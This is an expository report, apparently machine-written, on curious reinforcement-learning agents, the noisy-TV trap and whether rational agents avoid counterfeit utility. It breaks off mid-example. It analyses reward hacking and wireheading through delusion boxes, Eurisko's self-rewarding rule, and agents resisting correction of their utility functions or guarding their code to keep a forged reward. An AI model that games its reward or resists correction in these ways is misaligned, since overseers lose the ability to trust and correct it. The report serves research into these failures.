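# Curious agents and the noisy television: a test of the claim that rational agents avoid counterfeit utility

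## Background: counterfeit utility, curiosity rewards and the noisy television

An agent obtains counterfeit utility when it receives a signal of success without the outcome that the signal should measure. The idea is modelled on counterfeit money. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy observes that money is society's measure of the value of goods and services. A forger acquires money without producing either. Students who copy their assignments do the same with marks. Yampolskiy takes these examples from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had asked whether advanced AI systems would behave like the forger.

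Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their measurements of utility from corruption, because a forged success does nothing for the goals they already have. But some programs in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward, appear to settle for a false sign of success. These programs are rewarded for curiosity, and they can get stuck in front of a source of random images because every new image brings more reward. When Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a randomly changing television into a maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, their curious agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly.

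### Agents, rewards and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives observations of its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a single number. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one per cent.

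A utility function, a concept from economics, gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses it to describe what a rational system is trying to achieve. Reward and utility are both numbers that an agent tries to make large, but a reward is a signal the agent receives, whereas a utility function can assign a value to an event the agent never learns about.

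### Why designers reward curiosity

Many tasks give almost no reward until they are finished. A robot arm may need a long sequence of movements to succeed, and an agent that starts with random movements may never complete it. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of one point at the far end and none elsewhere. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from.

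Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the program computes from the agent's own experience, such as its surprise, rather than from success at the task. The ordinary task reward is then called extrinsic. The total reward at each step is the extrinsic reward plus the intrinsic reward times a weight, usually written β. In the nine-room maze, agents given a curiosity bonus typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

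The most common bonus of this kind is the prediction-error bonus, which uses a second network beside the policy. This network, the forward model, forecasts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. After the agent acts, it receives an intrinsic reward equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the real observation. The program also trains the forward model on each observed transition, so a transition the model can learn gives less reward the next time. The agent therefore has to go somewhere less familiar to keep its reward up, which is the purpose of the bonus.

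Burda and colleagues compute the prediction error on features, a condensed description of the image that another network produces, because errors on raw pixels may come mostly from small, irrelevant details. They also treat squared error as a special case of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome. The two are equal, up to scale and a constant, when the forecast is a bell curve of fixed width.

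An agent can make progress in many games through curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments with no task reward. In 70 to 75 per cent of the 48 Atari games among them, depending on the features used, the curious agent scored higher than random play. In Breakout, for example, a ball knocks out bricks for points, and each missing brick leaves a less familiar pattern. Losing the last life brings back the opening wall, which the model already predicts well. An agent rewarded only for surprise therefore scores points and avoids dying. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at placing novelty along the path to the goal. In a few games curious agents did worse than random ones, so the curiosity bonus is a good substitute for a progress reward only where surprise and progress coincide.

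### The coin pixel

A screen with two pixels can show how they differ. Each pixel is either black (0) or white (1). The first is always white, and a fair coin toss decides the colour of the second at each step. At the start, the forward model has no information about the pixels, so it predicts 0.5 for both.

On the first step, the white pixel gives a squared error of (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. Suppose each round of training moves the forecast halfway to the true value of 1. The next forecasts are 0.75 and 0.875, and the errors fall to 0.0625, then 0.0156, and continue towards zero. The total reward from this pixel, summed over all steps, is one third.

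The best forecast for the coin pixel is 0.5. If the model forecasts *p*, its expected squared error is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which equals 0.25 + (*p* − 0.5)². At *p* = 0.5 the error is exactly 0.25 whichever way the coin falls, and more tosses don't reduce it. By the second toss the agent has collected more reward from the coin than it could ever collect from the white pixel. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from watching the coin for ever is 25, compared with about 0.33 for the white pixel.

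The same formula separates two kinds of uncertainty. If the model starts with a wrong estimate for the coin and forecasts 0.9, its expected error is 0.41, of which 0.16 comes from the wrong estimate and 0.25 from the coin's randomness. The 0.16 reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can remove. The 0.25 reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors and remains however much data the model gets. An explorer should seek epistemic uncertainty, but the prediction-error bonus is the sum of both.

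Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the error more finely, into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the part that no amount of learning can remove, such as the coin's 0.25. Variance is the part that depends on which examples the model has seen, and it shrinks as the model sees more. Bias is a systematic gap between the model's average forecast and the true average, which can persist if the model is too simple for the pattern. They argue that a curious agent should go where the variance is large, but it observes only the total error.

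Bias also means that the trap does not require true randomness. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a class of models or a partial view of the surroundings can have the same effect. A pixel that followed the binary digits of pi would be deterministic, but a small network would predict it no better than it predicts the coin.

A low weight on the bonus does not necessarily help. In one test on Atari games, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 and the game score a weight of 1. At that curiosity weight and a discount factor of 0.99, the coin pixel still provides a return of 0.25. The environment could also contain an exit that is worth one point and ends the episode, reached by a route that the model already predicts perfectly. If the exit is 138 or more steps away, its discounted value is below 0.25, so the agent gets a higher return by staying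 with the coin. Staying is then not an error about return, which is the only standard that training applies.

### The noisy television and its two forms

A noisy TV is any source of unpredictable observations that keeps earning the agent intrinsic reward after it has nothing more to learn from them. The coin pixel is a very small example. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) splits the next observation into a part that follows from the agent's situation and action and a random part independent of both. As the random part grows, it dominates the observation, and the reward it produces dominates the intrinsic reward.

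They distinguish two forms of noise. With state noise, the television is already on and shows noise whatever the agent does. With action-triggered noise, the agent holds a remote control, and the noise appears when it presses a button.

One of the feature networks that Burda and colleagues tested learns by working out, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Features trained this way tend to leave out whatever the agent does not affect, so a television that flickers by itself should add little to the bonus. This defence fails if the agent has a remote control, because a change of channel is then evidence of which button the agent pressed, and the features have to keep it. Burda and colleagues gave their agents such a remote. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, also from 2018, concerns a related problem in a maze simulator, where the troublesome action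 is firing a shot. It avoids most of the problem with a bonus that does not count an observation as new if it is one step away from the last.

The noisy-TV problem is almost as old as the curiosity bonus. A conference paper, Schmidhuber (1991), *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, described a curiosity reward based on prediction error. A second paper from that year, Schmidhuber (1991), *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, instead based the reward on the expected change in the reliability of the model's predictions, so that the controller would seek situations where it had learned to expect to learn something. Under this reward, an agent gains nothing from watching a coin whose odds its model already knows. Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial environment that included randomness, where it could outperform earlier model-building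 controllers. Mavor-Parker and colleagues count this approach as the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem.

The name "noisy TV" came much later, and researchers usually cite Burda and colleagues' 2018 work for it. That work calls the noisy TV "a common thought experiment", so the phrase was probably already in circulation. Burda and colleagues turned the thought experiment into an actual test by building a noisy TV. Seven years later, Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

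### Reward-seeking and goal-seeking

Whether such an agent has accepted a counterfeit depends on what it was trying to obtain. Omohundro's talk gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register of the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, it can use a small subprogram to increase the count without playing chess, but a false count adds no utility if the function refers to games actually won. The robot that maximizes its register is open to wireheading, which is obtaining reward by acting directly on the mechanism or input that delivers it. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into a reward area of a rat's brain, and the rat pressed the lever that sent the current and ignored its food.

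In this report, an agent is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because they raise the reward signal, whatever produces it. An agent is goal-seeking if it chooses actions because they bring about the outcome the reward was meant to track. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes much the same distinction. It contrasts reinforcement learners whose only goal is expected reward, and which may hijack their own reward function, with a future kind of system whose utility function assigns values to states of affairs.

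Tomasik (2014) suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that agents may leave their reward signals alone for either of two reasons: they are not clever enough to find out how to fake them, or they are clever enough to see that faking them would defeat their goals. Behaviour alone does not always show which explanation is right, and a chess robot that doesn't fake its reward could fit either. Yampolskiy grants that many people expect clever agents to refrain, but concludes that wireheading in rational, self-improving systems above a certain capacity is an unsolved problem.

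The agent in front of the television is also hard to classify. Designers intend the bonus to measure learning, but random images yield it without any learning, and the agent takes it. This looks like the pursuit of counterfeit utility, which Omohundro predicted rational agents would avoid. But nothing in the agent represents learning as a goal, and nobody has tampered with the reward register. The bonus is computed correctly, but it counts noise as ignorance, so the attraction could instead be a measurement failure. The two readings imply different results from repairing the bonus. If the measure is at fault, a bonus that excluded aleatoric uncertainty should end the attraction to noise, and nothing else would need fixing. If reward-seeking is at fault, the better bonus would remove one counterfeit, and the agent would take the next one it came across.

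## The argument that a rational agent avoids counterfeit utility

Omohundro claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Guarding against counterfeit utility is one of these drives. It comes late in his argument and depends on earlier steps. He posted the paper in November 2007, published it in 2008, and gave a ten-minute version as a talk in March 2008.

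### From having a goal to guarding it

The argument starts from a broad definition of intelligence. In the talk, Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The full paper, of which Omohundro (2024) is an authorised Polish reprint, adds that any sophisticated system can predict the consequences of its actions.

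Some of those actions change the system itself. A faster algorithm helps with every later task, so even a small improvement is worth a lot if the system runs for a long time. But a careless change could alter the system's goals, and everything it did afterwards would serve different goals. The system therefore has a reason to study its own workings before changing them. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly, because a goal that is only implicit in a complicated program might be lost when the program is rewritten.

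Goals also conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers can decide how much time to spend studying each by comparing the utilities of the outcomes. When the outcome is uncertain, the robot averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro relies on a theorem from microeconomics that an agent either behaves as if it maximizes this average or has a weakness that can make it lose resources and get nothing in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who will therefore keep paying for tickets between the three cities without any lasting gain. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only those weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a self-improving system can search for all of them in advance. Omohundro grants that the system judges its changes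 by its own model of the world, which may be wrong, and that full rationality usually needs too much computation, so real systems can only approximate it.

A system with an explicit utility function has a strong reason to protect that function. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who rewrites its utility function so that it loves burning them. Under its present values, the agent would consider that future worse than being destroyed. He expects such systems to keep copies of their utility functions and to use encryption and error correction against tampering.

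Omohundro allows exceptions, in which an agent changes its utility function because its present function favours the change. An agent might have the odd goal of maximizing the time during which its stored utility function is zero. An agent short of memory might delete a part of the function that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a taste for revenge and show it to an enemy to make its threats credible. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds the case of a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.

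### The counter of won games

An agent can create counterfeit utility without changing its utility function, by corrupting the instrument that measures how well it is doing. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes from the 2008 paper, Omohundro explains how a chess machine that values won games would decide whether to inflate the counter that records them. The machine uses its model of the world to examine a version of itself that inflates the counter, and finds that this version wins fewer games because it spends its time on the counter. The machine therefore rejects the change and works to prevent it.

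Suppose the machine wins five games a day and looks a hundred days ahead. If it keeps playing, it forecasts 500 wins and a count of 500. If it installs a program that increases the counter, it forecasts no wins and a count of one million. A machine built to win games keeps playing, because 500 wins is better than none, while a machine built to enlarge the counter installs the program, because one million is more than 500. Both have the same model of the world and make the same forecasts, so the first machine is protected by the content of its utility function and not by intelligence alone.

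The machine whose goal is to win still needs the counter that keeps its score. An accurate score helps it find out which openings work, and a false one would lead it to study the wrong things. So it has a reason to keep the score accurate, even when nobody else is checking.

Omohundro's paper introduces this topic through human weaknesses, listing drug addiction, gambling and television addiction among the problems that arise when companies profit from irrational behaviour. He sees these weaknesses as a stage on the way to rationality, since competitors look for them and we have to remove them or perish. That pressure is missing where nobody exploits the weakness and the agent can't redesign itself.

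### Eurisko's parasite rule

One early program, Eurisko, did accept counterfeit utility. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976. It searched for new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports work in eight areas, including number theory and the design of naval fleets and computer chips. Eurisko stored a numerical "Worth" with its concepts. The operation that joins two sets, for example, had a Worth of 650. The program could also rewrite its own control procedure, which Lenat stored as data, though he says its attempts always produced bugs.

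Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. Omohundro's 2008 paper describes a rule that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It discovered nothing, but it got a very high rating because it appeared to share responsibility for every success. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of another episode. During an overnight run, Eurisko changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

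In the first episode, a rule falsified its own record while the standard for success stayed the same, and in the second, the program lowered the standard. In response, Lenat moved the code that judged success out of the program's reach. Yampolskiy expects that kind of barrier to work for early systems but fail against a superintelligent one, which could break through it or get someone else to.

Eurisko could improve itself, but the two episodes don't seem to be counterexamples to Omohundro's argument. As Lenat and Omohundro describe them, neither involved a forecast of how many discoveries the program would make after the change. The parasite rule didn't need a plan, because it only had to arise once and receive high ratings.

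### Three premises

The argument needs three premises about the agent:

1. Its utility depends on the state of the world, and not merely on a register or an observation.
2. It has a model of its own measuring devices, including the ways in which they can go wrong.
3. It judges any change, to itself or to its instruments, by its present utility function.

The chess machine fails differently depending on which of the three is missing. Without the first, it aims for a large count and writes one. Without the second, it can't distinguish the count from the wins, so it installs the program because it predicts one million real wins. Without the third, it evaluates a new utility function by that function's own standard, so its best choice is a function that gives every outcome the maximum score.

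A weaker version of the first premise may be enough. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Daniel Dewey, who considers agents whose utility depends on their whole history of actions and observations. If such an agent tampers with a sensor, the tampering is part of that history, and a properly designed utility function will give less weight to the sensor's later readings. The agent doesn't need direct access to the state of the world, but it needs a utility function that can detect tampering, which leaves much of the work to the designer.

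Real AI systems may not satisfy these premises. *AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak claim, that a generic AI could end up with Omohundro's drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence for the weak claim in his paper but says the strong one needs more assumptions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) calls it a major mistake to think that even a simple chess algorithm is a dangerous mechanism awaiting its opportunity. Omohundro can reply that his argument covers only sufficiently powerful systems, but that limit also excludes many existing programs. For example, the reinforcement learners of the early 2010s failed the second premise because, according to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they did not model themselves.

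### Computing utility from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to satisfy the first premise. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then calculates utility from things in that model, such as the result of a chess game, instead of from the latest image or reward. Suppose a chess robot hangs a picture of a won game in front of its camera. The image now shows a victory, but the robot's model contains a picture, a camera and an unfinished game, so its utility stays the same.

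Hibbard then asks whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function to enjoy the picture. In his formal model, the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases expected value as measured by its current utility function. He proves that such an agent will not modify itself. The proof doesn't depend on computing utility from a model of the world, so it supports the third premise and not specifically the first.

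In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends the approach by explaining why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now. He also describes agents with model-based utility that decline a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

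The method has drawbacks. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard concedes that it leaves no simple mathematical expression for the utility function. Somebody also has to connect the description of the goal to the right parts of the model that the agent builds, and that model has to be accurate. Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will suffer much simpler failures than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

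That answer is fair for errors the agent soon discovers. But an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated utility will tend to pick actions whose utility it overestimates, and some of those errors do no visible harm. For example, a curious agent that mistakes noise for something it can learn gets another reward, and it can't tell from the reward that its model is wrong.

### When an agent keeps its utility function

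Hibbard's proof does not establish which agents reason in the way he assumes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent. In their formal model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate what real agents can do, because an agent that declines to modify itself under these conditions would also decline with fewer opportunities.

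The value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of everything after it. This definition leaves open whether the agent scores the future with its present utility function or with the one it will have then. It also leaves open whether the agent assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions or takes into account that a changed policy will choose them.

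Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that careful play earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, and that after the change the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of 1 is worth 100 in total.

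| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act later | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Present or future | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 50 | About 10 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the constant function is optimal for such an agent, because doing so gives the maximum value. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command because it assumes that it will go on playing as before. It may therefore damage itself by accident.

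The proof that the realistic agent avoids counterfeit utility works one step at a time. Suppose the present policy chooses the best action by the original utility function, and consider a replacement policy that would do worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, adopting the replacement would lower the expected value of its action, so the best action can't include it. Any new policy must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

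Hibbard had shown that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself, and he required a strict gain before the agent would make a change. Everitt and colleagues go further and show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even when it breaks ties at random. They also note that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents, which can still ruin themselves through indifference.

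But the theorem doesn't establish that the agent avoids counterfeit utility. In the chess example, the agent's utility is the reward it receives. A realistic agent keeps that utility function, but it may still reprogram the chessboard to send high rewards for lost games. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't rule this out. Under the third premise, the agent keeps whatever utility function it already has, so an agent whose utility is the number in a register will keep trying to increase that number.

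Realistic agents have other drawbacks. They resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen utility function. They may also remove their own exploration methods, because exploration usually lowers the utility they expect. If a designer gave such an agent a curiosity bonus only to help with its real task, the agent might switch the bonus off whenever it judged that curiosity no longer helped.

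### Yampolskiy's objections

Yampolskiy accepts that an agent would choose well if it knew what a change would do, but he doubts that it could know. Those who expect rational agents to keep their goals often use an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy replies that in practice someone who finds a pill doesn't know what it does, and a complete analysis of its effects is next to impossible. He argues that even a superintelligent machine that judged changes to its reward function correctly 99 per cent of the time would go astray as soon as it was turned on, because it would make trillions of decisions per second.

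With an error rate of one per cent, the chance of having made no mistake falls below one half after 69 decisions. But this calculation applies only if every decision is about self-modification and every mistake is dangerous. Most decisions have nothing to do with self-modification, and an agent that wrongly refuses a good change only misses an improvement. Omohundro also expects a system to analyse a change at length before making it. An agent that accepted only changes it was almost certain about could bring its rate of dangerous errors far below one per cent.

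Caution doesn't fully answer Yampolskiy, because an agent that refused every doubtful change would give up most of the self-improvement that Omohundro's argument starts from. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't answer him either, because it assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues say that removing this assumption is an important next step. Yampolskiy adds that the value of a change depends on how far ahead the agent looks, so a change that seems good over a year could turn out badly over a century.

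His other objection is that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and could then swap its present goal for an easier one. One reply, following the Gandhi example, is that a machine that wants to win chess games has no reason to want an easier goal, because adopting one won't win any games. The objection has force only if the agent's utility is already the fulfilment of goals in general, or if the agent has no definite utility.

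Yampolskiy thinks people are in the latter position. He attributes drug use to people having no explicit reward function, and says that without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity. People strongly committed to a cause should then be less prone to it, and he cites Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Hibbard's account of why he avoids methamphetamine, since both men attribute resistance to goals a person already has. They disagree about how often agents have such goals, and the main difficulty with curious agents is whether they have them.

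### Three readings of the attraction to noise

Omohundro's rational agent is curious only when curiosity serves its goals. His chess robot buys chess books and hires tutors because they help it win, and it would have no reason to watch random images. The agents that stay in front of a noisy TV do so because their designers reward surprise itself. Whether they are counterexamples to his argument depends on what their utility function is, if they have one.

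Suppose the agent's utility is the prediction-error bonus. Noise then gives the agent genuine utility by its own standard, and only the designers, who wanted it to learn, have reason to call that utility counterfeit. If the agent also satisfied the second and third premises, it would keep watching after finding out that the screen was random, and it would try to stop anyone from switching the screen off. It would also have a reason to sabotage its own forward model. In the two-pixel example, if the agent could freeze the model's forecast for the white pixel at black, that pixel would produce a squared error of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total would be 100, four times the total from watching the coin pixel. An agent that would do this doesn't want to learn. If its utility were instead the number in the bonus register, it would write a large number there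 and ignore the television.

The agent's utility could instead be knowledge, with the bonus as its estimate of how much it can learn. The television is then a source of counterfeit utility, and the second premise fails because the agent doesn't know that its measure counts randomness as ignorance. If this reading is right, the agent will leave once it learns that the screen is random. It should also accept a better measure, even one that gives a smaller bonus, and refuse to freeze its forward model.

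An agent that valued knowledge and could examine its own errors should discover that its measure of knowledge is faulty. After a thousand tosses, its average error on the coin pixel is still about 0.25, so watching longer has not improved its predictions. If the agent keeps watching for a very long time, that counts against the reading that it values knowledge, unless it has no way to check its measure. A pixel that follows the digits of pi is a less clear case, because a more capable model could learn to predict it, and an agent that expected to improve might reasonably come back. The reading also requires some part of the agent to represent knowledge as a goal, and the simplest curious agents have no such part.

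Finally, the agent may have no utility in Omohundro's sense, only habits that reward has strengthened. It turns towards the screen because doing so brought reward during training. It never compared futures with and without the television, just as nothing in Eurisko had to plan the parasite rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, do not modify their policies in the sense used in the theorems. Learning changes the agent's policy, but the agent never chooses that change as an action.

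If an agent visits the screen only out of habit, it should continue to do so when its designers switch the bonus off after training has ended. It should not guard the screen, prefer one measure of learning to another, or work out a route to a better source of noise that it did not encounter in training. Omohundro's argument would not apply to such an agent. He expects partly rational systems to become more rational because any part that can weigh consequences will try to extend its influence, but an agent that acts only out of habit has no such part.

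Repairing the bonus can't show which reading is right. If designers train a new agent with a bonus that ignores randomness, all three readings predict that it will lose interest in the television, because its utility is different, its estimate is better or its training has formed other habits. A more informative test would leave the trained agent unchanged and alter its situation, for example by showing it a new route to a stronger source of noise. An agent that wanted the bonus and could plan would take the new route. An agent that acted from habit would go back to the old screen, but so might one that wanted the bonus and planned badly.

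## Proofs about ideal agents offered a false input or a source of noise

Observers can only infer what a trained agent values, if it values anything. An ideal agent is easier to study because theorists write down its utility function. They assume that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility and work out what it would do. Most of the agents below are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfectly rational learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its past actions and observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans for the weighted average. No computer can do this exactly, so the results describe what a utility function leads to under perfect planning.

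### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave four such agents control over their inputs. They split the surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box that every observation passes through. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program takes the real observation and returns the one the agent receives. At first the program returns the real observation unchanged, and the agent sees the truth until it chooses a different program. The inner environment can't read the program.

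The first of the four is a reward agent. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is the sum of these rewards over a fixed number of coming steps. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Whether it does so depends on *P*, the probability it assigns to the box existing. Let *r* be the mean reward it expects without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least *P* per step, because it gets 1 whenever the box exists. If it doesn't, it expects *r* in worlds that have a box and at most 1 in worlds that don't, for a total of at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*) per step. Using the box is therefore better when *P* > *Pr* + 1 − *P*, which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

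With *r* = 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. With *r* = 0.9, it has more to lose and needs to be about 91 per cent sure. These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes that a failed attempt yields no reward and that the agent would otherwise get the maximum reward in a world without a box. If the agent instead expected a reward of 0.5 in either kind of world, it would use the box at any probability above one half. If a failed attempt also lost it no reward, any probability above zero would be enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to find good evidence of the box.

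The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Its utility depends only on its observations, so if the goal is to win a chess game, the agent succeeds when it receives the observations that a won game would produce. Suppose the box can produce them in three steps, while winning the game takes ten. Using the box is then worth at least *P* × 2⁻³ and playing is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. The agent needs less evidence of a box when winning the game takes longer.

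This agent pursues an appearance, so it is not goal-seeking in the sense used in this report. Omohundro's argument requires a utility that depends on the state of the world. None of the four agents has one, so their use of the box doesn't contradict him.

The prediction-seeking agent gets one point for every observation it forecasts correctly. Once it believes that the box probably exists, it programs the box to replace real observations, which it might forecast wrongly, with something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau compare the use of the box to human drug use. They find the comparison closer for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to block out the real world, than for the reward agent, which overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else.

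The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can by some distant time. Formally, its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total weight of the environments that fit the history *h*. The box doesn't help with this, because the agent wrote the program and already knows the output, and every environment that contains a box would have produced the same output. Suppose 1,024 equally weighted environments remain, all with a box. The agent can't rule out any of them by watching its own program, but ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations of the inner environment could leave just one.

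Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently. Trying it once could still be worthwhile, since that would help show whether the box exists. Their claim also covers a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

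They briefly mention a fifth agent, which gets one point whenever an observation differs from its forecast. It is the closest of their agents to a program with a prediction-error bonus. They conclude that it can't use the box to maximize its utility either, because a text it has just written won't differ from its forecast.

An agent that uses the box can still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In one special case, the reward agent can only remain as it is or turn into a simple program that always sets its reward to 0. With its reward fixed at 1, the only threat to that reward is being rewritten, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Omohundro expected rational agents to protect themselves so that they could keep pursuing their goals, but this agent does so to keep collecting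 a forged reward.

### Surprise without ignorance

The knowledge-seeker's good behaviour depends on the assumption in Ring and Orseau's model that every candidate environment is a deterministic program, which always gives the same observation in response to the same actions. If the agent can't predict an observation, the candidates it still considers possible must give different observations, so it will learn something by seeing which one occurs and ruling out some of the candidates.

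Orseau had proposed this kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) as one that needs no teacher and explores its world in the best possible way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that in deterministic computable worlds, agents seeking surprise and agents seeking information both approach the best achievable performance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an exception even among deterministic worlds. Its example uses semimeasures, which are environments whose probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. An agent that doesn't correct for the missing probability may fail to seek knowledge.

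Randomness is a bigger problem. In a random world, ρ(*h*) is the probability of the history, averaged over the candidate environments, rather than the weight of the environments that remain. Each toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair halves this probability. After ten tosses it is less than a thousandth of its earlier value, and the agent's utility has gone up even though the agent has ruled out no environments. The agent therefore watches the coin, although the same utility function made it turn down the delusion box.

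Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), explain the problem through the agent's forecast. The forecast probability of an observation *o* is

ξ(*o*) = Σ *w*(ν) ν(*o*),

where ν stands for a candidate environment, *w*(ν) is the agent's belief in it and ν(*o*) is the probability that it gives to *o*. A low ξ(*o*) can come from divided beliefs, which are epistemic uncertainty, or from candidates that are themselves random, which is aleatoric uncertainty. A utility that depends only on ξ can't distinguish the two.

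Their survey compares three utilities:

- The Shannon agent's utility is −log₂ ξ(*o*), the surprise of the observation in bits. A forecast probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives 2.
- The Square agent's utility is −ξ(*o*), which also favours improbable observations but can never rise above zero.
- The information-seeking agent's utility is the change that the observation makes to the beliefs *w*.

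The Shannon and Square agents are entropy-seekers, since entropy is the average surprise of a forecast whose probabilities are correct. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker is the Square agent with the probability taken over the whole history instead of one observation. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeker to deal with random worlds. The paper shows that the agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that would trap it permanently, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

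### Information gain in bits

An observation's Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old. Information gain is the average of this quantity over the observations that might follow an action:

Information gain = Σ ξ(*o*) × Σ *w*(ν | *o*) log₂ [*w*(ν | *o*) / *w*(ν)]

The outer sum runs over the possible observations and the inner sum over the candidate environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove that this expected information gain equals the average divergence between what each candidate predicts and what the agent predicts overall. That divergence is the expected surprise minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which candidate was true. So information gain is the surprise that the Shannon agent collects minus the part due to noise.

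Three coins show the difference. The agent knows that the first is fair. The second comes up heads 90 per cent of the time or tails 90 per cent of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The third always lands on the same side, but the agent doesn't know which.

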